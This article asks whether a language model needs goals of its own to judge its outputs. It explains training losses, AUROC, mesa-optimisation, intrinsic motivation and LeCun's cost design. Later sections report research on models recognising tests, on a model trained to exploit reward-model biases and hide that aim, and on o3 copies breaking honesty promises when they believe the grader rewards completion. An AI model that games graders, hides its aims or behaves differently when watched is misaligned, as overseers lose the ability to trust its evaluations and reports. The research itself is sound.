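# Does an AI system need goals of its own to judge whether its outputs are relevant or correct?

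## What is being asked?

Language models are computer programs that produce text, and they run chatbots such as ChatGPT. People also use them to check text, including text that the same model has just written. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether a model can really do that checking. Some hold that whatever judges an answer must have a goal of its own, and that a language model has none because people chose everything its training aimed at. Others hold that a suitable checking process inside the system is enough, wherever its standard came from.

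Suppose a user asks a model when the last train leaves. The model replies that the line opened in the 1840s, that it once carried mostly coal, and that electric trains replaced steam about a century later. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't tell the user when the last train leaves.

The reply is correct but irrelevant. An output is correct if it is true or, for a task like an equation, if it solves the stated problem. It is relevant to the extent that it bears on what someone in the situation wants. A reply can also be relevant but incorrect. "At 23:40" is the kind of answer the user asked for, but it is false if the last train went at 23:10. In *Ragas* (2023), a method for scoring systems that look up documents before they answer, the relevance score does not depend on whether an answer is factual, but it is lower if the answer is incomplete or padded. Part of a reply can also be relevant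 while the rest is not. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names Germany as the country of Albert Einstein's birth and then adds Germany's population.

Tests with an answer key tend to hide the difference between relevance and correctness. A grader with "23:10" on the key would mark the railway history wrong. Whoever wrote the key had already decided what the question was asking for, so the grader only had to check correctness. Outside a test, someone or something also has to decide what the question is asking for.

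Goals enter the question through relevance. *Realize What Matters* (2026) applies a theory from cognitive science to the handling of long texts, and takes from it the observation that relevance depends on what one is trying to accomplish. A history of the railway is a poor reply to a user on a platform who wants to get home, but it would be a fine reply to somebody writing a local guidebook. Judging relevance therefore requires a purpose, and on the platform the obvious candidate is the user's wish to get home. Much of the dispute is about whether a purpose borrowed from the user is enough.

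### How a language model works

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). Given a stretch of text, the model estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To produce new text, the software selects a token with a relatively high probability, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). After "The last train leaves at", most of the probability will presumably fall on tokens that could begin a time of day. The probability of the token "23" is a prediction about the text, not the probability that the last train leaves after eleven, though the two may well be related.

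The computation runs through a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and a large model has billions of weights. They start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them automatically in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes these stages.

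In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text from books, encyclopedias and the internet. After each prediction, the training procedure changes the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. These changes reduce the training loss, which for a language model chiefly measures how low a probability the model gave the actual next token (the usual formula is called cross-entropy). Truth and usefulness affect the loss only insofar as they affect what people write. Millière and Buckner say that models at this stage have "no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful, or inoffensive language".

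Developers then tune the model, partly on examples of good replies and partly by reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that training on examples is still next-token prediction, only on different text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, each answer gets a score, called the reward, and the procedure shifts the weights towards whatever produces high-scoring answers. The score can come indirectly from people. Raters rank several replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict such rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. For mathematics and computer code, a program can often check the result directly.

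Relevance enters the training objective more directly here than in pre-training. A rater would surely rank a departure time above a history lesson, so the tuning explicitly penalises the history lesson. But the loss, the rankings and the checks are still externally specified objectives, chosen by people rather than by the system.

Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. If the user complains that the history was no help, the complaint becomes part of the text from which the model predicts, which may improve the next reply without changing the weights. Developers sometimes update models by further tuning. Many recent systems also write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can revise a draft before the user sees it.

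### The argument

The case against self-assessment circulates in several versions. Spelled out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To judge an output, a system needs a standard to judge it by.
2. A standard needs a goal, since an output is good or bad only relative to something that somebody is after.
3. The goal must be the system's own.
4. A language model has only a training loss that others chose.
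5. Therefore a language model cannot judge whether its outputs are relevant or correct.

Few authors assert the whole argument. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) comes close to the conclusion in arguing that a language model recombines strings of characters whose meaning "technically cannot matter to the system", and so truth is not a criterion for its output. Support for the individual premises comes from other authors, who disagree with one another.

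In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Sutton's complaint about language models rests on premise 2. Without a goal, he said, there is "no right thing to say", and hence nothing for a model to learn from while it is in use. In reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever brings reward, but designers commonly choose that reward. When Patel brought up models that solve olympiad problems, Sutton granted that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof and is "in some way given that goal". He seems to accept a goal that comes from outside, at least in mathematics, so his argument neither relies on premise 3 nor supports it.

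The argument for premise 3 comes from theorists of biology and cognition. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that only living things pursue goals of their own, while machines have purposes imposed by someone else. If nothing in your world is good or bad, they write, "you cannot realize what is relevant for you". But the user on the platform needs to know what is relevant for the user. Even if nothing is relevant for the model, it takes a further step to conclude that the model cannot tell what is relevant for someone else.

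Premise 2 looks much safer for relevance than for correctness. Whether the last train leaves at 23:10 doesn't depend on what anyone wants, although someone who wants nothing might have no reason to check. Premise 4 depends on the word "only". The loss is a number that the training procedure computes to adjust the weights, and it doesn't by itself establish whether the adjusted network contains anything that counts as a goal. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake they call the Redescription Fallacy, which is concluding that a system lacks some capacity because its workings can be described in humbler terms. A piano can be described as hammers striking strings, yet it produces harmony. "It only predicts the next token" is a description of this kind. To conclude from it that the system cannot judge, one would have to show that no arrangement of such predictions could amount to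 judging.

### Three claims in one

People who say that a system needs goals in order to judge its outputs may have any of three things in mind.

The weakest claim is the mechanism claim, that a system needs an evaluative mechanism to assess its outputs. An evaluative mechanism is a process in the system that scores an output against some standard and can reject what the generating process produced. It must be able to reject outputs because a process that approved every draft would not be assessing anything. In the platform example, the mechanism would be whatever gives the railway history a low score even though the history was probable token by token.

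The goal claim adds that the standard has to come from a goal of the system's own. Both "own" and "intrinsic" need explaining. Machine-learning researchers apply "intrinsic" to certain kinds of reward, while *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) connects it with an interest in the task itself. For now, calling a goal the system's own means something more than that people trained or told the system to pursue it.

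The stake claim, which is specifically about relevance, is that a system can assess relevance only if things can go well or badly for it, as they can for living things. Jaeger and colleagues accept both this claim and the goal claim. They hold that true motivation can arise only from precariousness, the condition of a being that has to keep itself going or perish.

The mechanism claim can be true while the goal claim is false. For example, station software might compare each draft reply with the timetable and block the ones that don't match. Without the comparison, false times would get through, so the software needs the mechanism. But its standard comes from the railway company, and nobody would say the software has a goal of its own. If blocking a false time counts as assessing it, a standard set by someone else is enough for that kind of assessment. Someone who holds the goal claim can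 answer that the software assesses nothing and that the company uses it to assess replies. The dispute is then partly about the word "assess", and no measurement of how well the software sorts replies could settle it.

The goal claim can likewise be true while the stake claim is false. A hypothetical system might pursue proofs as a goal of its own, in as strong a sense as anyone likes, even though it has no life to lose and nothing good or bad can happen to it. If it can tell a promising step from an idle one, and an otherwise similar system without the goal cannot, then this ability depends on having goals but not on having stakes. Human beings have both, so they are not an example of this, but they do show that the content of a goal can be far removed from survival. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that people act on goals and intentions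 that "transcend mere biological values". Jaeger and colleagues could grant this and still insist that only a being that has to stay alive could have such goals.

The opposing view, that a checking process is enough, also goes beyond the mechanism claim, which is only that a system needs such a process. Anyone who holds the opposing view must also deny the other two claims, and that denial needs separate evidence.

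### Measuring self-assessment

Part of that evidence comes from experiments that compare a model's confidence, meaning its estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, with the facts. A researcher can ask the model to state this estimate as a number or can read an estimate from the model's internals. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses stated numbers and also a substitute, which is how often the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. If eight runs in ten give 23:10, the agreement score is 0.8.

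Confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. The first is calibration, which means that confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration alone is a weak achievement. A model that gets 60% of its answers right is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer 60% confidence, but that confidence is useless for picking out the mistakes because it is the same for every answer.

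The other is how well confidence puts right answers above wrong ones, which researchers measure with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve shows what happens as one lowers the bar for accepting answers: how large a share of the right answers gets in, against how large a share of the wrong ones. The area under it equals a probability that is easier to grasp. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how often the right one has the higher confidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes this as

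AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻),

where C⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and C⁻ that of the wrong one, so that ties count half.

Take four answers. Two are right, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.2. That makes four pairs of a right answer with a wrong one:

| | Wrong answer at 0.7 | Wrong answer at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer at 0.9 | correct order | correct order |
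| Right answer at 0.6 | wrong order | correct order |

Three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means wrong answers tend to receive higher confidence than correct ones. The model above that always assigns 0.6 scores 0.5, because all its pairs are ties. Halving all four confidences would change the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.75, since the order stays the same. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives the extreme example of a model whose confidence never exceeds one in a thousand but whose AUROC could still be perfect.

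An AUROC well above 0.5 shows that a score varies with correctness, which is some evidence of an evaluative mechanism but far from proof. The right and wrong answers in each pair usually come from different questions, so a model could do well just by having low confidence on hard questions, without examining its answer to any of them. AUROC also doesn't measure relevance unless someone first sorts the answers into relevant and irrelevant instead of right and wrong. Otherwise, true but irrelevant statements about the history of a railway would count as right, and high confidence in them would count as a success.

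A model's statements may also differ from the information in its internals. As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from them. To build a probe for correctness, a researcher records the activations for many answers already known to be right or wrong, fits a weighted sum of those numbers that separates the two groups, and tests it on answers not used in the fitting. If the probe works on those answers, the activations contain information about correctness in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe could in principle classify the reply on the platform as bad from the activations of a model that still sends it.

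## Does a language model know what it is trained for?

According to premise 4 of the argument above, a language model has only a training loss that others chose. Critics often add that the model optimises this number without knowing why. This claim does not distinguish between what the training algorithm does, what the trained model does, and what information the model holds about its training. The algorithm reduces the loss, while the trained model produces outputs and can do so without representing the loss. The model may still hold a good deal of information about how people trained it, and experiments can test whether it does.

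### One training step

For a single token, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training reduces the average of this number over a very large amount of text. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, and 0.05 costs 3.0.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The last train leaves at 23:10", and after the first five words the model gives the token "23" a probability of 0.5. The model arrives at its probabilities by computing a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converting the scores:

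pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The two formulas imply that the slope of the loss with respect to the actual token's score is p − 1, which here is −0.5. The minus sign means raising the score of "23" would lower the loss. If the model had given "23" a probability of 0.05, the slope would be −0.95, so training would push the score up almost twice as strongly.

The procedure then works backwards through the network to find out how each weight affects the scores. Take a single weight, and suppose that raising it slightly raises the score of "23" by twice as much and leaves the other scores alone. The slope of the loss with respect to this weight is then 2 × (−0.5) = −1. The procedure subtracts a small multiple of the slope, say 0.01 times:

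new weight = old weight − 0.01 × (−1) = old weight + 0.01.

As a result, the score of "23" goes up by 0.02, its probability rises from 0.500 to 0.505, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.683. A real training step adjusts billions of weights at once, using slopes averaged over many tokens.

Only the number −1 reached the weight. It gives a direction and a size, but no information about why "23" was the right token or why the developers wanted a lower loss. The arithmetic would be the same if the sentence came from a novel, or if somebody had mistyped 22:10. So the critics are right about the update, but concluding from this that the finished network holds no reasons either would come close to the Redescription Fallacy.

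When the finished model answers a user, there is no actual next token to compare its prediction with, and the software doesn't compute this loss.

### Selected by an objective, or pursuing it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes the purpose for which a system was selected from a goal that the system pursues. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone searched for a design that would, but the cap itself does no searching. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The training algorithm meets this definition because it searches through possible weights. The trained network may also meet it, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser, and its objective can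 differ from the one used in training.

Their example of such a difference is an agent trained to find the door in a maze. All the doors in training happen to be red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. The two agents behave differently only in a maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red. A language model could presumably diverge from its training in the same way. As long as raters catch every mistake, giving correct answers and giving answers that look correct to raters earn the same score.

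Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, similarly argues that reinforcement learning does not automatically make a system care about reward. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. Those computations are about rubbish and need not involve the button. Turner extends the argument to loss signals, which also only reshape the network.

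Turner rejects the natural objection that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. He replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always came along with reward, such as clean floors. He adds that evolution selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on copies of their genes) but did not produce organisms that aim at it, as the objection's reasoning would imply. Hubinger and colleagues make the same comparison, citing people who decide not to have children.

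The comparison shows that selecting for something need not produce a system that pursues it. It can't show how often this happens, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that it would not hold up under close scrutiny. They note, for example, that evolution selects DNA, which shapes a brain only indirectly, while training sets each weight of a network directly. A more important difference for this question is that early humans could not learn what evolution had selected them for, whereas developers train language models on text that includes descriptions of how such models are trained.

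Hubinger and colleagues also ask when training would favour a network that searches. They suppose that training can apply a limited amount of optimisation, P. Some of it can go into ready-made responses for N different kinds of situation. The rest, f(x), can go into building a network that does an amount x of searching whenever a situation comes up. The best x is the one that maximises

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

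Suppose P is 1,000 units and building a network with x = 10 uses 200 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, ready-made responses alone provide 100 units for each, while the searching network provides 80 + 10 = 90. With 100 kinds of situation, the searching network provides more, at 8 + 10 = 18 units for each compared with 10. The model is a toy, as its inventors say, and it assumes among other things that every kind of situation needs a completely different response. Still, it suggests that varied tasks favour learned search, and continuing arbitrary text is among the most varied tasks.

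In 2019 this was nearly all theory. Since then, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has presented evidence that agents trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, plan their moves internally, although their training algorithm contained no planner. The paper also reports signs of internal planning in a second game, Mini PacMan. So training can produce something like the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues described, at least in small games. These results do not yet show that a language model represents an objective and searches for outputs that satisfy it.

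Turner's thesis has a more mixed record. He later restricted it to one family of training algorithms, and the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* relays an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of others. Turner himself describes one of these, value iteration, which keeps a table of the future reward expected from each situation and uses it to choose actions. He also said he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained language model, as it usually does for chatbots.

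Xu and Yuksekgonul (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that language models contain information related to reward, concentrated in a small share of their units. The activity of some units predicts how much reward to expect from the current point in an answer, and the activity of others tracks the error in that prediction from one step to the next. "The model only has a loss" is therefore a poor description of what is inside, although estimating how well an answer is going is different from representing the training loss or wanting the reward.

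### What models can report about themselves

Some experiments test what a model can report about its own training by giving it a new habit through further training and then asking about it. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained models on examples of decisions that followed randomly chosen weightings, such as caring three times as much about a flat's size as about its age. The examples never stated the weightings, and because they were random, the models couldn't guess them from common sense. The models could still report effectively how heavily they weighed each attribute, and training on correct reports improved their answers. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of add-on to a model's weights, was enough for this kind of self-description, although what the model represented about itself was specific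 to each domain.

Models are much worse at reporting habits that nobody has just trained into them. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested twelve model configurations on nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern, and 0 would mean no relation.

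| How Blandfort and Pawar predicted a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model predicts its own rates from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model predicts its own rates after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model sees the questions and predicts for "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models see the questions and predict for themselves | 0.35 |
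| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Seeing the questions helped, but asking the model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. On some of the tests the models all behaved alike, which left little self-knowledge to be had. But self-reports made from a description were just as weak on tests where the models differed a great deal, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.08. The largest and newest models did no better at this than the small ones.

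These results are hard to reconcile with *Looking Inward* (2024), in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data. The researchers took this as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. Blandfort and Pawar instead found that models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's. They also found that training a model on its own record can teach it some narrow self-predictions, but changes its behaviour in the process, so the predictions partly describe what it used to do. Models can apparently report some particular things that training has put into them, but they have no general ability to look up how they behave.

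Knowing one's habits is also different from knowing what they are for. The clearest test of this is in *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It used a language model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a second model that predicts how raters would rank replies. The training produced 52 separate habits that all served the same aim. Shenoy and colleagues added a small set of extra weights, trained on many other models to make each describe its own habits, and asked the model 100 general questions. It described 16 of the 52 habits, compared with 2 without the extra weights, but never stated that it was trying to get high scores from the reward model.

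The model may still have had information about this aim. Its earlier training had also taught it to conceal the aim, and the extra weights were trained on examples with only one habit to report. The experiment does show that a model can describe many effects of its training without describing what unites them.

### Recognising tests and graders

A model may also have information about the circumstances in which people train and test it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five closed questions about where each transcript came from, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

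Part of this success may come from cues that have little to do with testing. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that produced a real-use transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. The task was also easier than noticing a test while working on it, because the models were sorting finished transcripts and had a direct question to answer. There is also some evidence from models' internal activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes separated test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

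Some models write about what they are trained for without being asked. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) read the intermediate reasoning that the company's o3 model wrote at different points in reinforcement learning. The share of reasoning that mentioned being in an alignment test, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, grew from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stage of training contained no such tests. More general reasoning about scoring and supervision also became more common. This worries researchers because a model might behave well only when it expects to be checked. However, a model could recognise a test and still be wrong about which behaviour would earn a good score.

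A model's reasoning about a grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, doesn't prove that the grader affects what the model does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other's described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. None of the documents showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

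The researchers then put both copies in a situation where finishing a task meant breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Their measure was

gap = R(grader wants completion, leaders want honesty) − R(grader wants honesty, leaders want completion),

where R is how often the copy broke the promise. A copy from late in o3's reinforcement learning broke it 87% of the time under the first set of beliefs and 9% under the second, a gap of 78 percentage points. For a copy from early in the training the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16. The reason for setting the grader against the leaders is that a model told only about the grader might infer that everyone else wants the same thing, and in preliminary experiments models did exactly that.

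Højmark and colleagues separately compared coding habits, such as a preference for one kind of loop, using gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, and a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted by 86.

Since the researchers planted the beliefs, and most of them were false, these experiments don't show that a model knows what its real grader rewards. They also tested only versions of o3 without safety training, on a limited set of tasks. But they do show that information about a grader can change a model's behaviour, and that more reinforcement learning can strengthen the effect. This conflicts with the general argument of Turner's essay, though not quite with its exact claims. By Turner's definition, a "reward optimizer" would reliably take the reward and leave the task undone.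 Højmark and colleagues' definition covers any model whose behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, whether it values the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model that breaks a promise to finish its task fits their definition but not Turner's.

### Does knowing why matter?

Being able to state its training objective, even perfectly, doesn't help a model judge whether an answer is correct or relevant. Most chatbots can already write that they learned by predicting the next token, because their training text contains many sentences saying so. But if a passenger asks when the last train leaves, this doesn't help the chatbot work out whether the answer is 23:10 or 23:40, or recognize that a history of the line would be irrelevant.

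The reverse case, in which a system judges well without knowing why it was trained or selected, is at least as plausible. The Sokoban agents have no language in which to state an objective, yet if the evidence of planning is sound, they can tell a good sequence of moves from a bad one. Similarly, people could recognize an irrelevant answer long before anyone had heard of natural selection.

Knowing what it was trained for might help a model in one kind of case, where its raters were biased. If raters tended to prefer long answers, training would have favoured length, and a model that knew this could allow for it when checking a draft. But the same knowledge could just as well lead a model to pad its answers, much as beliefs about the grader led the late version of o3 to break its promises. To correct for the raters' bias, the model already needs some other standard for a good answer, and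 facts about its training don't provide one.

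## What would make a goal the system's own?

According to the goal claim, the standard for a good answer has to come from a goal of the system's own, often called an "intrinsic" goal. The word has at least five senses:

- The system computes the reward internally.
- The reward is not tied to a particular task.
- The system does the activity for its own sake.
- The goal arises from the system's need to maintain itself.
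- No designer chose the goal.

A goal can be intrinsic in some of these senses and not in others. An animal's hunger comes from inside its body, helps keep the animal alive and has no designer, but it is tied only to food. People who solve crosswords for fun do it for its own sake, although it does nothing to keep them alive.

### The word in psychology and in machine learning

The psychology paper *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing an activity for its inherent satisfaction rather than for a separable outcome. A pupil who does homework to avoid punishment has an extrinsic motive. So does a pupil who does it because it will help her in the career she wants, but she is acting on a goal of her own. Ryan and Deci treat how far a goal is a person's own as a matter of degree. People can take over a goal from parents or teachers, come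 to endorse it, and eventually fit it in with the rest of their values.

This complicates premise 3 of the argument against self-assessment, which says that the goal must be the system's own. If people can make an imposed goal their own, a machine's goal might also be its own even though designers chose it. But endorsing a goal seems to require other values to compare it with, and it is unclear what would count as such values in a language model.

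In machine learning, "intrinsic" describes what goes into the reward. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, distinguish this from where the reward is computed. By their definition, an intrinsic reward depends only on how a robot's signals compare with one another or with its predictions, whatever the signals mean. If a circuit inside the robot rewards it for having a full battery, that reward is internal but not intrinsic, because it depends on the meaning of one particular signal.

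Their typology has three families of rewards. Knowledge-based rewards depend on how the system's experiences compare with its expectations. Competence-based rewards depend on how well it achieves goals it has set itself. Morphological rewards depend on patterns among its signals at one moment, such as whether sight and touch change together. Belikov's (2026) looser criterion, in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, is that an agent must be able to compute the reward from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden facts about its environment.

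### Curiosity, learning progress and empowerment

The simplest knowledge-based reward is prediction error. The agent predicts its next observation, compares the prediction with what it then observes, and receives the size of the error as its reward:

curiosity reward = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖².

Rewarding an agent for its prediction error makes it seek out whatever it cannot yet predict. A language model's training loss also measures prediction error, but pre-training uses the error only to improve the predictions, while a curious agent also uses it to decide where to go next.

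Learning progress rewards the fall in error instead of its size. If E(t) is the agent's average recent error on an activity at time t, and k is some interval, then

learning-progress reward = E(t − k) − E(t).

Suppose an agent can spend its time on a puzzle or on watching random noise. With practice, its error on the puzzle falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Its error on the noise stays at 0.9, because there is nothing to learn. Taking these errors as the curiosity reward gives:

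| Activity | Earlier error | Current error | Curiosity reward now | Learning-progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Random noise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The curiosity reward is higher for the noise than for the puzzle, even before the agent has practised the puzzle. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent that stops exploring a building because it has found a screen full of static. The learning-progress reward is higher for the puzzle until the agent masters it, at which point the reward drops to zero and the agent moves on. A puzzle that is still too hard also yields no progress, so this reward alone cannot distinguish a task the agent isn't ready for from one that nobody could learn.

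The two rewards favour different activities, but both use the same prediction errors. The agent measures these errors before either reward determines whether it should seek or avoid them. In this example, at least, which of the two goals the agent has affects what it chooses to work on, but not its assessment of correctness. The choice of what to work on is closer to a judgement of relevance.

Empowerment is a reward for being in a position to affect what happens next. Belikov writes it as

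empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where s is the current situation, A is the agent's action, S′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could distribute its choices among its actions. The quantity I, called mutual information, measures how much the action reveals about the outcome:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large if many outcomes are possible, and the second is small if each action has a predictable result. In the middle of a grid, four moves lead reliably to four different squares, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a walled corner, two of the moves leave the agent where it is, so only three outcomes are possible and empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In front of a noisy screen that the agent cannot control, the two terms are equally large, so empowerment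 is zero.

Computing this exactly is usually impractical, so Belikov describes a shortcut in which a second model predicts the agent's action from the situations before and after it. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the second model gave to the true action, minus the logarithm of the probability with which the agent chose it. If the agent chooses among four moves at random and the second model identifies the move with certainty, the reward is log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits, the same as before. Belikov warns that an agent can earn this kind of reward by staying in a small area where it can switch among many situations.

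None of these rewards would help a chatbot answer the passenger who wants to know when the last train leaves. A chatbot rewarded for learning progress might discuss the history of the line instead, if it was learning fastest about that. A goal that is intrinsic in the machine-learning sense gives a system a standard for choosing what to do, but that standard may be the wrong one for judging what is relevant to somebody else.

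### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models, has proposed a design in which a system's goals are built in. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes a system that plans by imagining. One component proposes a series of actions, a second predicts the situations these would lead to, and a third scores those situations by their cost. The system then revises its plan to lower the cost, which has two parts:

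C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s).

The intrinsic cost, IC, measures how bad a situation s is in itself. Engineers write it and training never changes it, because LeCun wanted to prevent the system's behaviour from drifting. His suggestions include keeping energy supplies full, experiencing new situations and perceiving joy in people nearby. The trainable critic, TC, predicts the intrinsic cost that will follow later. It learns from memories of past situations by reducing the squared error

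‖IC(s at a later time) − TC(s now)‖².

A robot might have an intrinsic cost of 10 when its battery is nearly flat and 0 otherwise. Suppose it is far from its charger with 30% of its charge left, so its intrinsic cost is 0. The critic predicts a later cost of 2, but an hour later the actual cost is 10. The squared error is (10 − 2)² = 64, and training raises the prediction towards 10. Once the prediction reaches 10, a route that ends in the same position has a total cost of 0 + 10, while a route that ends at the charger has a total cost of 0 + 0 if the critic predicts no trouble there. The robot therefore returns to the charger before its battery is nearly flat.

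Like the station software that checks draft replies against a timetable, the critic applies a standard that other people chose. Engineers wrote the intrinsic cost that the critic predicts, but those predictions can still lead the system to reject a plan it has just generated.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that LeCun's design has an unsolved technical alignment problem. Byrnes objects that LeCun names some drives he wants the system to have but doesn't explain how to write a cost function that reliably produces the intended behaviour. If the cost falls whenever the system perceives joy, for example, the system could lower it by paying actors to smile. Byrnes sees a further problem with the critic, which learns from past experience to predict the intrinsic cost. The system plans using these predictions, but in an unfamiliar situation they may diverge from both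 the intrinsic cost and what the engineers intended.

Byrnes's objection is about safety, but it also bears on what "own" means. A critic that has learned the wrong lesson gives the system a preference that no designer chose. Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent, which heads for red things instead of doors, also has a goal that no designer chose. If that made a goal the system's own, a training error would be enough to give a system its own goal, and it is hard to see why such an error would make the system a better judge of its outputs.

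### Who chose the reward?

People may feel that an animal's rewards are its own in a way that a robot's are not. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, make the contrast less sharp. They observe that an animal's rewards are always internal. Food is outside the animal, but the signal that makes food rewarding comes from its brain, and evolution supplied the machinery that produces the signal. They represent evolution as a search for the best reward function:

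r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)].

Here h is the life history of an agent that learns from the reward r, F is its fitness, and E is the average over many environments and lifetimes. The agent only learns to obtain r and never has to represent F.

The best reward is often something other than fitness itself. In one simulation, agents lived in a grid with two boxes, and food appeared in the boxes only in the second half of an agent's life. Fitness depended entirely on eating, but the reward function that produced the highest fitness also rewarded opening boxes. Agents with this reward opened boxes long before there was any food in them, which an observer could reasonably have called play.

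So an animal's reward also comes from a process outside the animal. A robot's reward differs in that somebody chose it deliberately. The difference may matter for autonomy or responsibility, but it doesn't obviously affect how well a system can judge. LeCun's critic would predict a flat battery equally well if evolution, rather than a designer, had set the penalty for one.

The following table compares several rewards with a child's play.

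| Sense of "intrinsic" | Language-model training loss | Curiosity, learning progress, empowerment | LeCun's intrinsic cost | A child's play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed inside the system | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Not tied to a particular task | no | yes | partly | yes |
| For its own sake | no | unclear | unclear | yes |
| From a need for self-maintenance | no | no | partly | not directly |
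| No designer chose it | no | no | no | yes |

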